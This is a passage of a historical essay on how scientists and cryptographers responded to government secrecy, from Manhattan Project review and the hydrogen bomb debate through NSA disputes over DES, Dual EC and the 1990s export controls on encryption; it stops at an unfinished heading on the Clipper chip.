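The procedure worked much less well for scientists who wanted to discuss policy. Manley, one of the senior reviewers, described what would happen if a project employee wrote an article for the public. Even if the article contained no secrets, it might pass through a dozen offices and several committees, and possibly reach the President. Groves had also chosen the Tolman committee from the project's leading figures, so most scientists had no vote on the rules that bound them.

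### The hydrogen bomb debate

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, seemed to prove the federation right, since Soviet scientists had built a bomb within four years, but it led to more secrecy. Members of Congress discussed the test behind closed doors and, according to *To the Grave* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, debated whether they could ever trust the nation's top physicists. A few months later, Klaus Fuchs's confession showed that spies had helped the Soviet program, which made it harder to argue that secrecy accomplished nothing.

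That October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommended against developing a hydrogen bomb, potentially far more powerful than the bombs used on Japan. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The public could not read the advisers' report until 1974. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) argues that an open debate might have delayed the weapon, and that secrecy rested on the odd assumption that Soviet physicists wouldn't think of it themselves.

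When Truman ordered a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb in 1950, officials forbade everyone in the nuclear establishment to discuss technical matters. Scientists could still argue in public that the weapon was immoral, but they could not mention, for example, that building it would slow the production of atomic bombs, according to Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace*. They largely obeyed, and so often told audiences they couldn't say more that many people came to believe there was a single great secret, although nobody yet had a design that would work.

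The advisers thought government policy was wrong, so approval of it probably doesn't explain their silence. Someone who considers the hydrogen bomb evil has a good reason not to help other countries build one. Objectors could also hope to have more influence by working inside the government. *Containing science*, a history of scientists who opposed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, lists Hans Bethe, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner among those who worked within the government to restrain the arms race. They needed to stay on good terms with officials to do that, and would have lost their influence if they had published what they knew.

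### A profession behind the fence

Scientists who joined the laboratories had a professional life there. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a "classified community" with its own conferences, publications and committees. He calls scientists' acceptance of secrecy a "pragmatic and patriotic adjustment" to the Cold War.

Some scientists found this community a poor substitute for open research. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets* reproduces passages from Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book about the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. One physicist called classification "an abomination from a scientific standpoint". A young designer complained that nobody reviewed his group's work, so people could do it badly without anyone knowing. Staff couldn't list classified projects on a public résumé, and one man said that the longer you stayed, the harder it was to leave.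 These people disliked secrecy but followed the rules, as the structural view predicts.

Hugh Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996) gives the fullest account of how secrecy affected the scientists themselves. Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons until he debated a designer from the Livermore laboratory at a high school and liked him. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he began his interviews with a student's father, a designer who had escaped from North Korea and wanted to fight communism, and then asked each person he interviewed to suggest others. He moved to the town of Livermore, shared houses with laboratory employees, and spent time in churches, bars and the laboratory cafeteria, always explaining what he was doing. He relied on interviews because he could not watch classified work. The book ends with comments from nine people, including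 laboratory workers and antinuclear activists.

Gusterson found that the clearance investigation and the daily routine of guarding secrets helped turn recruits into weapons scientists. Secrecy set them apart as a somewhat isolated elite, made them loyal to the group, and got them used to being watched, and some eventually began to monitor their own behavior. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), passing the security checks added to their pride in their skill and patriotism, but the checks also discouraged them from going to peace activists' meetings. One wife learned what her husband worked on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

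Many of the scientists believed their bombs would deter war and so never be used. One had protested against the Vietnam War as a graduate student. When he finished his degree, physics jobs were scarce, and he chose nuclear weapons over conventional ones because he thought conventional weapons actually killed people, while nuclear weapons saved lives. He might never have considered either job in a better market, so it is hard to separate his conviction from his circumstances. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that many scientists preferred Livermore to a university because it offered strong funding without constant grant proposals or a fight for tenure.

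Gusterson's method probably favored people who were comfortable at the laboratory, because staff tend to recommend their friends, and those who had quit in disgust were harder to find. He also did his fieldwork forty years after the rules took shape, so it is better evidence of how secrecy lasted than of how it began. But he had arrived afraid of nuclear war, and he told Dreifus that he gradually absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and stopped having nightmares about it. That change is difficult to attribute to selection or pay, since the laboratory neither employed him nor gave him a clearance. If the scientists' company alone could change an activist this much, it could presumably change a recruit more, though losing one's fear of a weapon is not the same as approving of secrecy.

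### The Oppenheimer hearing

Fear, as well as pride and good funding, led scientists to accept classification. The loyalty investigations that Jahoda and Cook studied reached scientists too, and Vought's case showed that even lawful work on a book could later count against someone. The most famous case was Oppenheimer's. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, and a three-member board heard evidence the following spring. The charges concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, false statements he had made to wartime security officers, and his past ties to Communists, most of which officials had known about when they cleared him. Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands.

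The board voted two to one to recommend against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, although it found that he was loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. The commission upheld the recommendation in June 1954. The obvious lesson for other scientists was that discretion was not enough to keep a clearance, and that unwelcome advice could be used against them.

Scientists kept complying with secrecy after the hearing, which suggests that fair treatment was not essential to their compliance. Hundreds of Los Alamos scientists protested, and many physicists shunned Teller for years, but they directed their anger at people rather than at the secrecy rules. The design of the hydrogen bomb stayed out of print for another 25 years. Scientists may have kept quiet because they still thought that secret worth keeping, whatever they thought of the commission, because the hearing had frightened them,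 or for both reasons.

Objectors could also leave, and in the decade after the war they could easily find other work because universities were eager to hire physicists. Many critics probably left the laboratories early on. By the time Rosenthal and Gusterson did their interviews, jobs were scarcer and a long classified career was hard to explain to an outside employer. The departure of critics may therefore explain more of the agreement among the first postwar staff, while dependence on the laboratories for work may explain more of the later compliance. People still left occasionally. According to MIT Technology Review, one of Gusterson's subjects was so terrified by a nuclear test he witnessed that he eventually gave up weapons work.

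### The *Progressive* case

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on nuclear secrecy. Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He believed that secrecy made citizens leave nuclear policy to experts, and he wanted to change that by working out how a hydrogen bomb was built. He read encyclopedias and congressional records, toured weapons plants, interviewed officials and tried out his ideas on physicists without access to the secret. He produced a general description that lacked the measurements a builder would need.

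One reader of the draft passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print it and then gave it to the Department of Energy. In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to block publication. The judge agreed, and the ban lasted six months. DeVolpi and colleagues call it the longest prior restraint in American history.

DeVolpi and three fellow scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory that did not design weapons, had reviewed the draft for the magazine. They thought Morland could make his case with far less detail. Most of them saw no danger in the draft, because any team able to use the information could deduce it and would still need to spend billions of dollars. George Stanford worried that the article might prompt some country to start trying to build a hydrogen bomb. All four nevertheless helped the defense. So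 did Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, two physicists at Livermore. Kidder had once had major responsibilities for designing hydrogen bombs. Bethe had argued against building the hydrogen bomb, but he didn't think its design belonged in a magazine, and he supported the government in an affidavit.

Scientists with clearances were therefore on both sides. A clearance affected what scientists could know more than which side they took. Scientists without one couldn't tell whether Morland was right until the government's public affidavits confirmed that he largely was. When the Argonne scientists wrote to a senator to complain about the affidavits, the Department of Energy classified their letter. A student newspaper at Berkeley defied a government order and printed it.

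The government's case then weakened. The defense learned that officials had declassified a revealing weapons report by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together his own description of the bomb as a hobby. The government dropped the case, saying the secret was now public. It also risked losing, and withdrawing allowed it to avoid a ruling on whether information could be "born classified".

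Levi's theory predicts that a visible breach will encourage others, and this happened among journalists. The *Chicago Tribune* had also planned to print parts of Hansen's letter and challenged the government to stop it. But the defiance did not spread noticeably to people with clearances. The Justice Department investigated whether scientists at Argonne and Livermore had leaked secrets, and in 1980 it announced it would prosecute no one. Kidder stayed at Livermore. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he was later the laboratory's only public dissenter on nuclear testing, and he made his argument in a report for Congress.

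Publication also did little visible harm. Reporters who came to hear the secret were bored by it. Wellerstein notes that no new country, with the possible exception of Israel, developed hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War, because a country needed materials, experience and a large industry more than Morland's diagram.

### What the penalties don't explain

According to Wellerstein, nobody made a significant attempt to publish privately generated bomb information in the 1950s and 1960s. The threat of punishment explains much of this, but it explains less about people over whom the government had little power. In the 1970s several college students designed atomic bombs from open sources to show that nuclear materials needed better protection, and all of them agreed to censor their work. In 1974, three years after the *New York Times* had defied the government over the Pentagon Papers,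 a leaked history of the Vietnam War, one of the newspaper's executives told Congress that he had no difficulty with a law against publishing the design of a hydrogen bomb. The students and the newspaper did not depend on clearances, and they seem to have agreed that this kind of information was too dangerous to print.

Trust in officials mattered less than the consent view suggests. Quist thinks the Atomic Energy Commission probably lost much of its credibility with the public because it was needlessly secretive about radioactive fallout from weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s. Weapons scientists still kept their secrets through those years. They may have trusted the commission more than the public did, or they may have distrusted it but thought bomb designs should stay secret.

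The scientists' commitment to openness best explains what they fought for and when they stopped. They resisted most in 1945 and 1946, when Congress seemed likely to classify all of nuclear physics, and their resistance faded as the commission opened basic research. But the Soviet test, Fuchs's confession and the loyalty investigations fell in the same few years, so the cause is hard to isolate. Historians could test this explanation by studying the letters of scientists who left the bomb project for universities in 1946. The law still bound these scientists, but they no longer depended on a weapons laboratory for their pay or their friends. If they dropped their objections in 1948, when the commission opened basic research, the concession probably persuaded them. If they changed their minds only after the Soviet test, or stopped writing about the subject once the investigations reached their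 colleagues, fear of the Soviet Union or of their own government would be the better explanation.

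## Why academic cryptographers distrusted the National Security Agency

Weapons scientists kept the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets even when the commission lost credibility with the public. The NSA needed credibility more in its dealings with academic cryptographers in the 1970s, because it mostly had to ask for their cooperation. Congressional hearings had just damaged the reputation of all the intelligence agencies, and some researchers suspected the NSA of weakening a cipher meant for public use.

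### One agency with two jobs

A strong public cipher helps the NSA protect American communications but makes it harder for the agency to read foreign ones. Codebreakers also hide their successes so that their targets won't change codes. *Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979) says the Allies kept their solution of German ciphers secret for nearly 30 years after the Second World War. Because of this secrecy, outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA's advice about a cipher was meant to help its users or the people trying to read their messages.

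A declassified internal NSA history shows that officials felt the conflict too. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which set computer standards for the government, asked the agency to help it find a cipher for unclassified data. Some at the NSA feared that a good cipher would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the phone calls of American officials and defense companies, and it decided to help. Officials then discussed whether they could limit the damage with a cipher that would resist everything except a massive search for the key, yet be "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by someone with very expensive equipment.

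### The Data Encryption Standard

The bureau's first request for designs, in 1973, drew few responses. IBM answered a second request in 1974 with a modified version of Lucifer, a cipher it had supplied to Lloyds Bank in London for cash machines. The NSA gave Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM group, a security clearance and worked with him on the design. The bureau adopted the modified cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

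DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time. It splits each block into two halves and scrambles them in 16 rounds. In each round, it expands the right half from 32 bits to 48 by copying some of them, and combines the result with 48 of the key's 56 bits. It then splits the result among eight substitution tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. It rearranges the resulting 32 bits, combines them with the left half, and swaps the halves.

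Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, calls the S-boxes the source of the cipher's complexity. The other steps are linear, so without the S-boxes an attacker could solve them with simple algebra. Whoever filled in the S-box tables could therefore have strengthened the cipher or hidden a "trap door", a secret weakness that would let them read messages without the key.

*Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records in detail a workshop the bureau held on the design in September 1976. One participant remarked that the S-boxes didn't look random. Tuchman agreed and said that IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger, but he wouldn't explain how. He said that IBM had inadvertently used classified design principles and that the NSA had asked the company not to reveal them. The NSA had also asked IBM not to disclose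 the attacks the company had tried on its own cipher. Tuchman could say only that 17 man-years of analysis had found no shortcut.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, told the workshop that the "NSA has a vested interest in imposing a weak algorithm". An official from the bureau answered that it was wrong to assume impropriety without evidence, and invited the critics to say what was wrong with the S-boxes. But the critics lacked evidence partly because the design rules were secret. Most participants accepted Tuchman's explanation and favored adopting the cipher. Even Hellman was willing to agree that it was probably the best standard available, though he wanted the classified material released.

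### How long a search would take

Anyone could check whether the key was long enough. Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie imagined a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second:

2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys

10⁶ chips × 10⁶ keys per second = 10¹² keys per second

7.2 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹² = 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours

On average, the machine would find the key after ten hours, halfway through its search. Diffie and Hellman estimated that it would cost $20 million, too much for most criminals but not for a large intelligence agency. The same machine would need about seven months to try every 64-bit key, but less than five minutes to try every 48-bit key.

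Others thought the machine would cost far more. An earlier workshop had produced an estimate of at least $72 million, with completion in 1990. Tuchman estimated about $200 million and didn't believe anyone would build the machine. A longer key could also delay production of the chips. According to an official at the bureau, the chip maker Motorola had indicated that making its chip 10 percent more complex would probably add about two years.

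In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. It cost one-eightieth of the $20 million that Diffie and Hellman had estimated for their machine and took between five and six times as long as their machine's average search, so it did about 14 times as much searching per dollar. Hellman had told the workshop that computing was improving tenfold every five years, which would have meant a more than 10,000-fold improvement by 1998. The comparison is rough, since one search may be lucky and the foundation built only one machine, but it suggests that $20 million was much too low an estimate for the 1970s.

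Diffie and Hellman were still right that the short key was the weak point. Landau notes that faster, cheaper chips broke DES, although mathematicians had found cleverer attacks. She adds that it remained strong until the mid-1990s, several times longer than the government had reason to expect. By then it was hard to replace. When the NSA proposed a more sophisticated cipher in 1987, banks asked to keep DES because they had invested heavily in it. Diffie (1998) predicted that such investments would keep people using it for decades.

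### The Meyer letter

In November 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption. The following July, on Admiral Bobby Inman's first day as director of the NSA, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published their work. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. He named no authors, but he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's papers. He gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* soon discovered that he worked for the NSA (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

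Hellman was due to present new work with two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, at a symposium at Cornell University that October. He asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In a memo to Schwartz, Hellman acknowledged that secrecy about codes had been enormously useful in the Second World War. He argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that without it computers might one day make mass surveillance possible. He also wrote that he had tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but that its staff wouldn't tell him which subjects to avoid.

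Schwartz concluded that publication was legal but that a prosecution was possible. He said Stanford would defend Hellman but couldn't pay a fine or go to jail for him. He advised against letting the students speak, because they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would hurt them more than it would hurt a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to give their papers anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action.

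The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative. It found no government harassment of researchers, but said that vague regulations had created uncertainty that was bad for creative work. The internal NSA history also describes the letter as Meyer's own doing, but adds that he had been urging the agency to use the arms-export rules against publication, one of several methods the agency was considering. So researchers were probably wrong to think the NSA had sent the letter, but they were right to suspect that the agency was looking for ways to stop them from publishing.

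### Secrecy orders and research grants

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, Wallerstein recounts, the patent office sent Davida a secrecy order. If he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not say why it had issued the order, how long it would last, or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell.

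Both cases caused a furor in the press. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October. The orders met almost none of Tyler's criteria for fair procedure, since the inventors received no hearing and no explanation. Researchers learned from the government's retreat that publicity worked, perhaps better than a formal appeal.

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In the spring of 1977, two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation. The foundation agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for review, but said it would not accept a recommendation to reject one without reasons. The agency had already missed its best opportunity when it found the wording of a proposal from Ronald Rivest at MIT too general to raise concern and returned it without comment. Rivest then developed RSA, a practical public-key system, with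 Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men ask the agency for funding instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would be classified. The foundation funded him that December, but it required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided.

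MIT objected when the foundation proposed the same terms for Rivest. The university already sent its cryptography research to the NSA when it sought technical comments from other experts, and it considered the requirement unnecessary and contrary to its policy. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest got the grant in September 1981. MIT evidently objected because the original terms might have let the government stop the papers, not because the NSA would read them.

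A 1981 lecture for NSA staff, later declassified, explains why government funding didn't give the agency more power. The government paid for most serious academic work on cryptography, but many of the officials who awarded the grants came from universities and sympathized with researchers' concerns about academic freedom. These officials shared the norm of openness, so government funding didn't make researchers as compliant as the structural view would predict.

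### Inman's search for agreement

Inman first considered a law. The NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years. Violators would have faced up to five years in prison. The bill had no chance because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen military controls on business and universities. In November 1977, President Carter had given the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting communications unrelated to national security.

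According to the NSA lecture, officials also made "half-hearted attempts" to compare cryptography with nuclear weapons research, hoping for similar legal controls. The lecturer conceded that there was "no comparable public perception of clear and present danger" from ciphers. He thought the outcome would probably depend more on the good will of influential academics than on laws or money. This is close to the consent view, and it came from inside an agency that would have preferred more control.

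Inman had already begun to seek that good will. He visited Berkeley, where he and a suspicious faculty spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf". Then Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if the admiral was telling the truth and publication did endanger national security. By Inman's account, the mood changed instantly and they began to discuss compromises. If that account is accurate, the professors were willing to consider limits on publishing, and had refused to discuss them largely because they didn't believe him.

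In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by a director of the NSA. He warned of serious dangers from the uncontrolled spread of cryptographic information, but called for discussion so that each side could understand what the other had at stake. The Berkeley faculty had asked for an "honest broker" whom both sides trusted. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, took on this role with funding from the National Science Foundation.

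The council formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included university administrators, mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, and the NSA's general counsel. Hellman and Davida served on it. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because its members had no clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more willingly with a voluntary system.

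The group proposed a trial with these terms:

- The NSA would consult the technical societies about which subjects to cover, and invite authors to send it manuscripts when they submitted them to journals.
- It would reply promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
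- Authors and publishers could ignore the agency's requests or decline to take part at all.

Eight members agreed, including Hellman, whom Inman had lobbied privately. Davida wrote a dissent arguing that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls. His experience with the patent office had given him reason to doubt that officials would restrain themselves.

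### What happened to voluntary review

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the plan. It thought two had national security implications, and in both cases it reached an agreement with the authors that satisfied everyone. The internal NSA history likewise reports that reviewers asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. The agency even helped lift a secrecy order on one of Shamir's patent applications, and he thanked it. Hellman was among the first to apply for a grant from the NSA's new unclassified research program.

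Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers in the field and fewer than 100 papers a year. If the 46 papers represent about a year's submissions, researchers sent the agency nearly half of the field's output or more, though they faced no penalty for refusing. So academic cryptographers were more cooperative than their reputation suggests. But complying was a small burden, because they could submit a paper to a journal the same day they sent it to the NSA, and the agency rarely objected. Nobody knows how many would have agreed to suppress an important discovery.

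The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach journals and colleagues before the agency's reviewers noticed the danger, and that this risk would grow as more people entered the field. The plan was in use for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it eventually "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. The plan relied on asking a few dozen people, most of whom worked together, and it was harder to run when companies and many more researchers were involved.

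### Whether the distrust was warranted

The suspicion about the S-boxes turned out to be wrong. In 1990 Shamir and another Israeli researcher, Eli Biham, published differential cryptanalysis, an attack based on how differences between pairs of messages change as they pass through a cipher. It needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages to break DES, far too many to be practical. Landau writes that the designers had apparently known of the attack, and the internal NSA history says that the agency helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes. The secret design rules therefore probably protected users against a method that no outside researcher had yet discovered. Publishing the rules might have taught other countries how to attack ciphers or defend their own, so the NSA had a good reason for secrecy, but it couldn't explain that reason without revealing the attack.

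The NSA's conduct over the key size was less reassuring. Hellman had told the 1976 workshop that, according to his information, the NSA had set it. IBM said the key was shortened because its engineers needed eight of the 64 bits to check for errors. The Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. According to the declassified history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The workshop's participants had concluded that 48 bits would be too short for most applications, apparently without knowing that the NSA had wanted that length.

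In his 1979 speech, Inman called the accusation that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs judges this misleading, if not incorrect. Inman later explained that the cipher was meant to protect people and companies against everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. This compromise was defensible and might have been easier to accept if the agency had admitted it at the time.

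The NSA does not seem to have known an easy way to break DES. The NSA lecturer told staff that the agency could see no solution except trying every key, and that the director had approved the cipher even for some classified messages. He said the NSA was not breaking DES, but that if asked whether it could, he would reply, "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." The agency couldn't reassure outsiders because a yes or a no would help an adversary judge its skill, so an honest agency would give the same reply as a dishonest one.

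The same difficulty may explain why NSA staff refused to tell Hellman which subjects to avoid. Bomgardner writes in *Non-Secret Encryption* that three British government cryptographers had secretly developed public-key methods by 1973, and that the NSA considered the idea classified when Diffie and Hellman published it. If the NSA had warned Diffie and Hellman away from the idea, they would have learned that it was worth pursuing.

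A later standard gave the critics better grounds for distrust. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys, and in 2006 the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, approved a generator called Dual EC that the NSA had promoted. It uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it multiplies Q by a secret number, s, to produce its output, and multiplies P by s to produce the next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. Then:

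e × (sQ) = s × (eQ) = sP

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knows the number e that relates the two points can calculate the generator's next secret number from its output and so predict all the numbers that follow. The standard that specified the generator did not explain where the points came from. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007, but they couldn't show that anyone knew e. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency appeared to have engineered the weakness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology told people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard.

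Both DES and Dual EC contained unexplained values that outsiders had to take on trust. The values made DES stronger and apparently made Dual EC breakable, but users could not have told the difference from the NSA's assurances. Publishing the designers' reasons, as Hellman demanded in 1976, would have helped in both cases. Dual EC can't justify the suspicion that researchers already held in 1976, and it is not evidence about the honesty of the officials who worked on DES.

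### Distrust beyond the universities

Some of the worry about DES came from outside universities, which suggests that cryptographers did not resist only because scientists expect to publish. One of the most worried people at the 1976 workshop was John Scantlin of Lexar, a company that wanted to use DES to protect large transfers of money. His firm had studied the S-boxes, and he said that "the more we carry forward our own analysis, the more uneasy we become". Scantlin had no papers at stake, but he wanted to know whether the cipher was safe. He also suspected that secrecy gave IBM an advantage in making the chips.

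Hellman both distrusted the NSA and wanted recognition. His memo to Schwartz, his attempts to avoid the NSA's subjects and his vote for voluntary review show that he would accept some limits if officials explained them. But he later admitted that personal ambition had influenced him during the DES dispute. He recalled thinking, "Forget about what's right", because he would never again have such an impact on society. His papers brought him recognition, as Merton would expect, and distrust of the NSA gave him a more respectable reason to publish.

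Davida's objections depended less on the agency's honesty, because even a truthful NSA could not easily have separated basic research from its applications, and a later director could have made a voluntary system compulsory. Better relations with the agency would not have won over the many young professors who, according to the lecturer at the NSA, regarded academic freedom as absolute.

Some of the disagreement was about values rather than trust or publishing. Walling, Parker and Wood consulted more than 60 experts for *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (1981), a study for the Commerce Department. They criticized a policy built on an "adversary relationship" between national security and civilian cryptography, because insecure banks and telephone systems could also endanger the country. They recommended that the government avoid using arms-export rules against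 scientific talks, and that it issue secrecy orders only after showing that the threat outweighed the benefits of disclosure. But they doubted consensus was possible on many points. Many of the facts were secret. People also weighed privacy, commerce and intelligence differently, so officials could have been completely honest about the facts without settling the argument.

The harm the NSA predicted was slow to arrive. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that demand for encryption grew more slowly than he had expected and that the damage to intelligence was less dramatic than he had feared. Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's history center, concludes that the agency kept doing its job successfully. Neither is a neutral judge, and any lost intelligence may still be secret. Even so, researchers who distrusted the agency in the 1970s seem to have been more accurate about the consequences of publishing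 than about the S-boxes.

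## Whether open defiance defeated the export controls on encryption

Most academic cryptographers of the 1970s and 1980s were willing to discuss their publications with the NSA. In the 1990s a looser network of programmers gave strong encryption away without consulting the agency, and some of them set out to break or mock the export rules. The government lifted most of those rules in January 2000. But software companies had also been asking for that change, so the programmers may deserve less credit than the timing suggests.

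### The cypherpunks

The cypherpunks were programmers, mathematicians and engineers who began meeting in California in 1992. At the first meeting, Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, read his *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), which predicted that encryption would let people trade and talk anonymously, beyond the reach of regulators and tax collectors. May thought that no government could stop this, but he conceded that many of the government's fears were valid. Criminals would use the technology, people would sell national secrets, and there might even be "abhorrent markets for assassinations".

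The mathematician Eric Hughes made a more careful argument in *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), which defined privacy as the power to choose what one reveals about oneself. He argued that anyone who takes part in a transaction will remember it, and in a free society nobody can forbid them to talk about it. People can therefore protect themselves only by revealing less, which requires encryption and anonymous payment. Governments and companies gain from talking about people, so they won't supply these tools. Programmers have to write them and give them away, because privacy depends on other people using them too. Hughes added, "We don't much care if you don't approve of the software we write."

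Martin Hellman had been willing to accept limits if the NSA explained them. Hughes's argument did not depend on whether officials were honest or had consulted anyone, so an explanation would not have answered it. In Levi's terms, the cypherpunks resembled conscientious objectors more than citizens whose consent depends on fair treatment. May accepted only one of the two parts of perceived justification. He agreed that strong encryption would do harm, but denied that restricting it would prevent the harm.

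### PGP and the investigation of Zimmermann

The most important act of defiance came in June 1991, before the cypherpunks first met, when Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted e-mail with public keys. In *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), he explained that a Senate bill had alarmed him. It included a non-binding resolution that, if it had become law, would have made manufacturers of secure communications equipment build in "trap doors" for the government. He wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal, and he gave PGP away so that it would spread too widely to suppress.

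Someone posted PGP to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and it was soon in use abroad. After RSA Data Security, which held a patent on part of the method, complained, the Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting arms without a license. Zimmermann swore in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that customs officers detained him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and questioned him without his lawyer. He maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the Internet himself.

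Prosecutors dropped the case on January 11, 1996. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), they charged no one over the 1991 posting, gave no reasons, and warned against reading a change of policy into the decision. Zimmermann's defense lawyer thought they either lacked proof or feared that a court would overturn the export law. Simson Garfinkel, who had written a book about PGP, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* that the government still hadn't said whether putting software on the Internet counted as exporting it.

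The investigation made the rule look ineffective, because PGP meanwhile spread around the world, and a conviction could not have recalled the copies. The rule also looked absurd, because Zimmermann had revealed no secret. He told the Senate that he had written PGP from published research and that other people "could have and would have done it". The government had investigated him as a possible arms exporter for putting public knowledge into a convenient form. But few people who wanted private e-mail could have built the program from journal articles, so the controls could slow the use of encryption even though they concealed nothing.

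### Books, disks and T-shirts

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook that printed complete encryption programs. Officials ruled that anyone could export the book. When Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same programs, they ruled that it was a "defense article" and needed a license.

MIT Press raised the same question about PGP in January 1995, when it asked the State Department to confirm that the publisher could export a book containing the program's entire source code (the text that programmers write and a computer translates into a working program). The publisher pointed out that a scanner could read the typeface. When it received no reply, it wrote again to say that it would publish unless it heard back within ten days, and it released the book in March. By the time of his declaration, Zimmermann had heard informally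 that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on an answer. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version and turned it back into working software.

If the officials exempted books, their rule would delay a foreign programmer only as long as it took to scan or type the pages, but controlling books would mean censoring a university press. In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* exempted printed code, kept the controls on disks, and reserved the right to restrict print that a scanner could read. By then the distinction mattered little. Testimony to Congress, *Before the House Judiciary Committee*, noted that an Internet site in Italy carried the source code from a cryptography textbook, which anyone could check against the printed listings.

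Supporters made a similar point with T-shirts. Adam Back, a British cypherpunk, had reduced the RSA encryption method to a few lines of Perl code, which they printed on the shirts. RSA had been public since the 1970s and Back's version came from Britain, yet an American who e-mailed it back there could in theory be exporting a weapon. Wearing a shirt carried little risk, so the shirts are weak evidence of how much anyone would sacrifice for the cause. But they helped people with no knowledge of cryptography see the problem with the export controls.

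Officials could reply that they had never expected to stop a determined person with a scanner. They wanted to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products, and they had some success. The National Research Council found that the controls had been reasonably effective for hardware and had noticeably slowed the worldwide spread of cryptography, though software was much harder to contain.

### The Clipper chip

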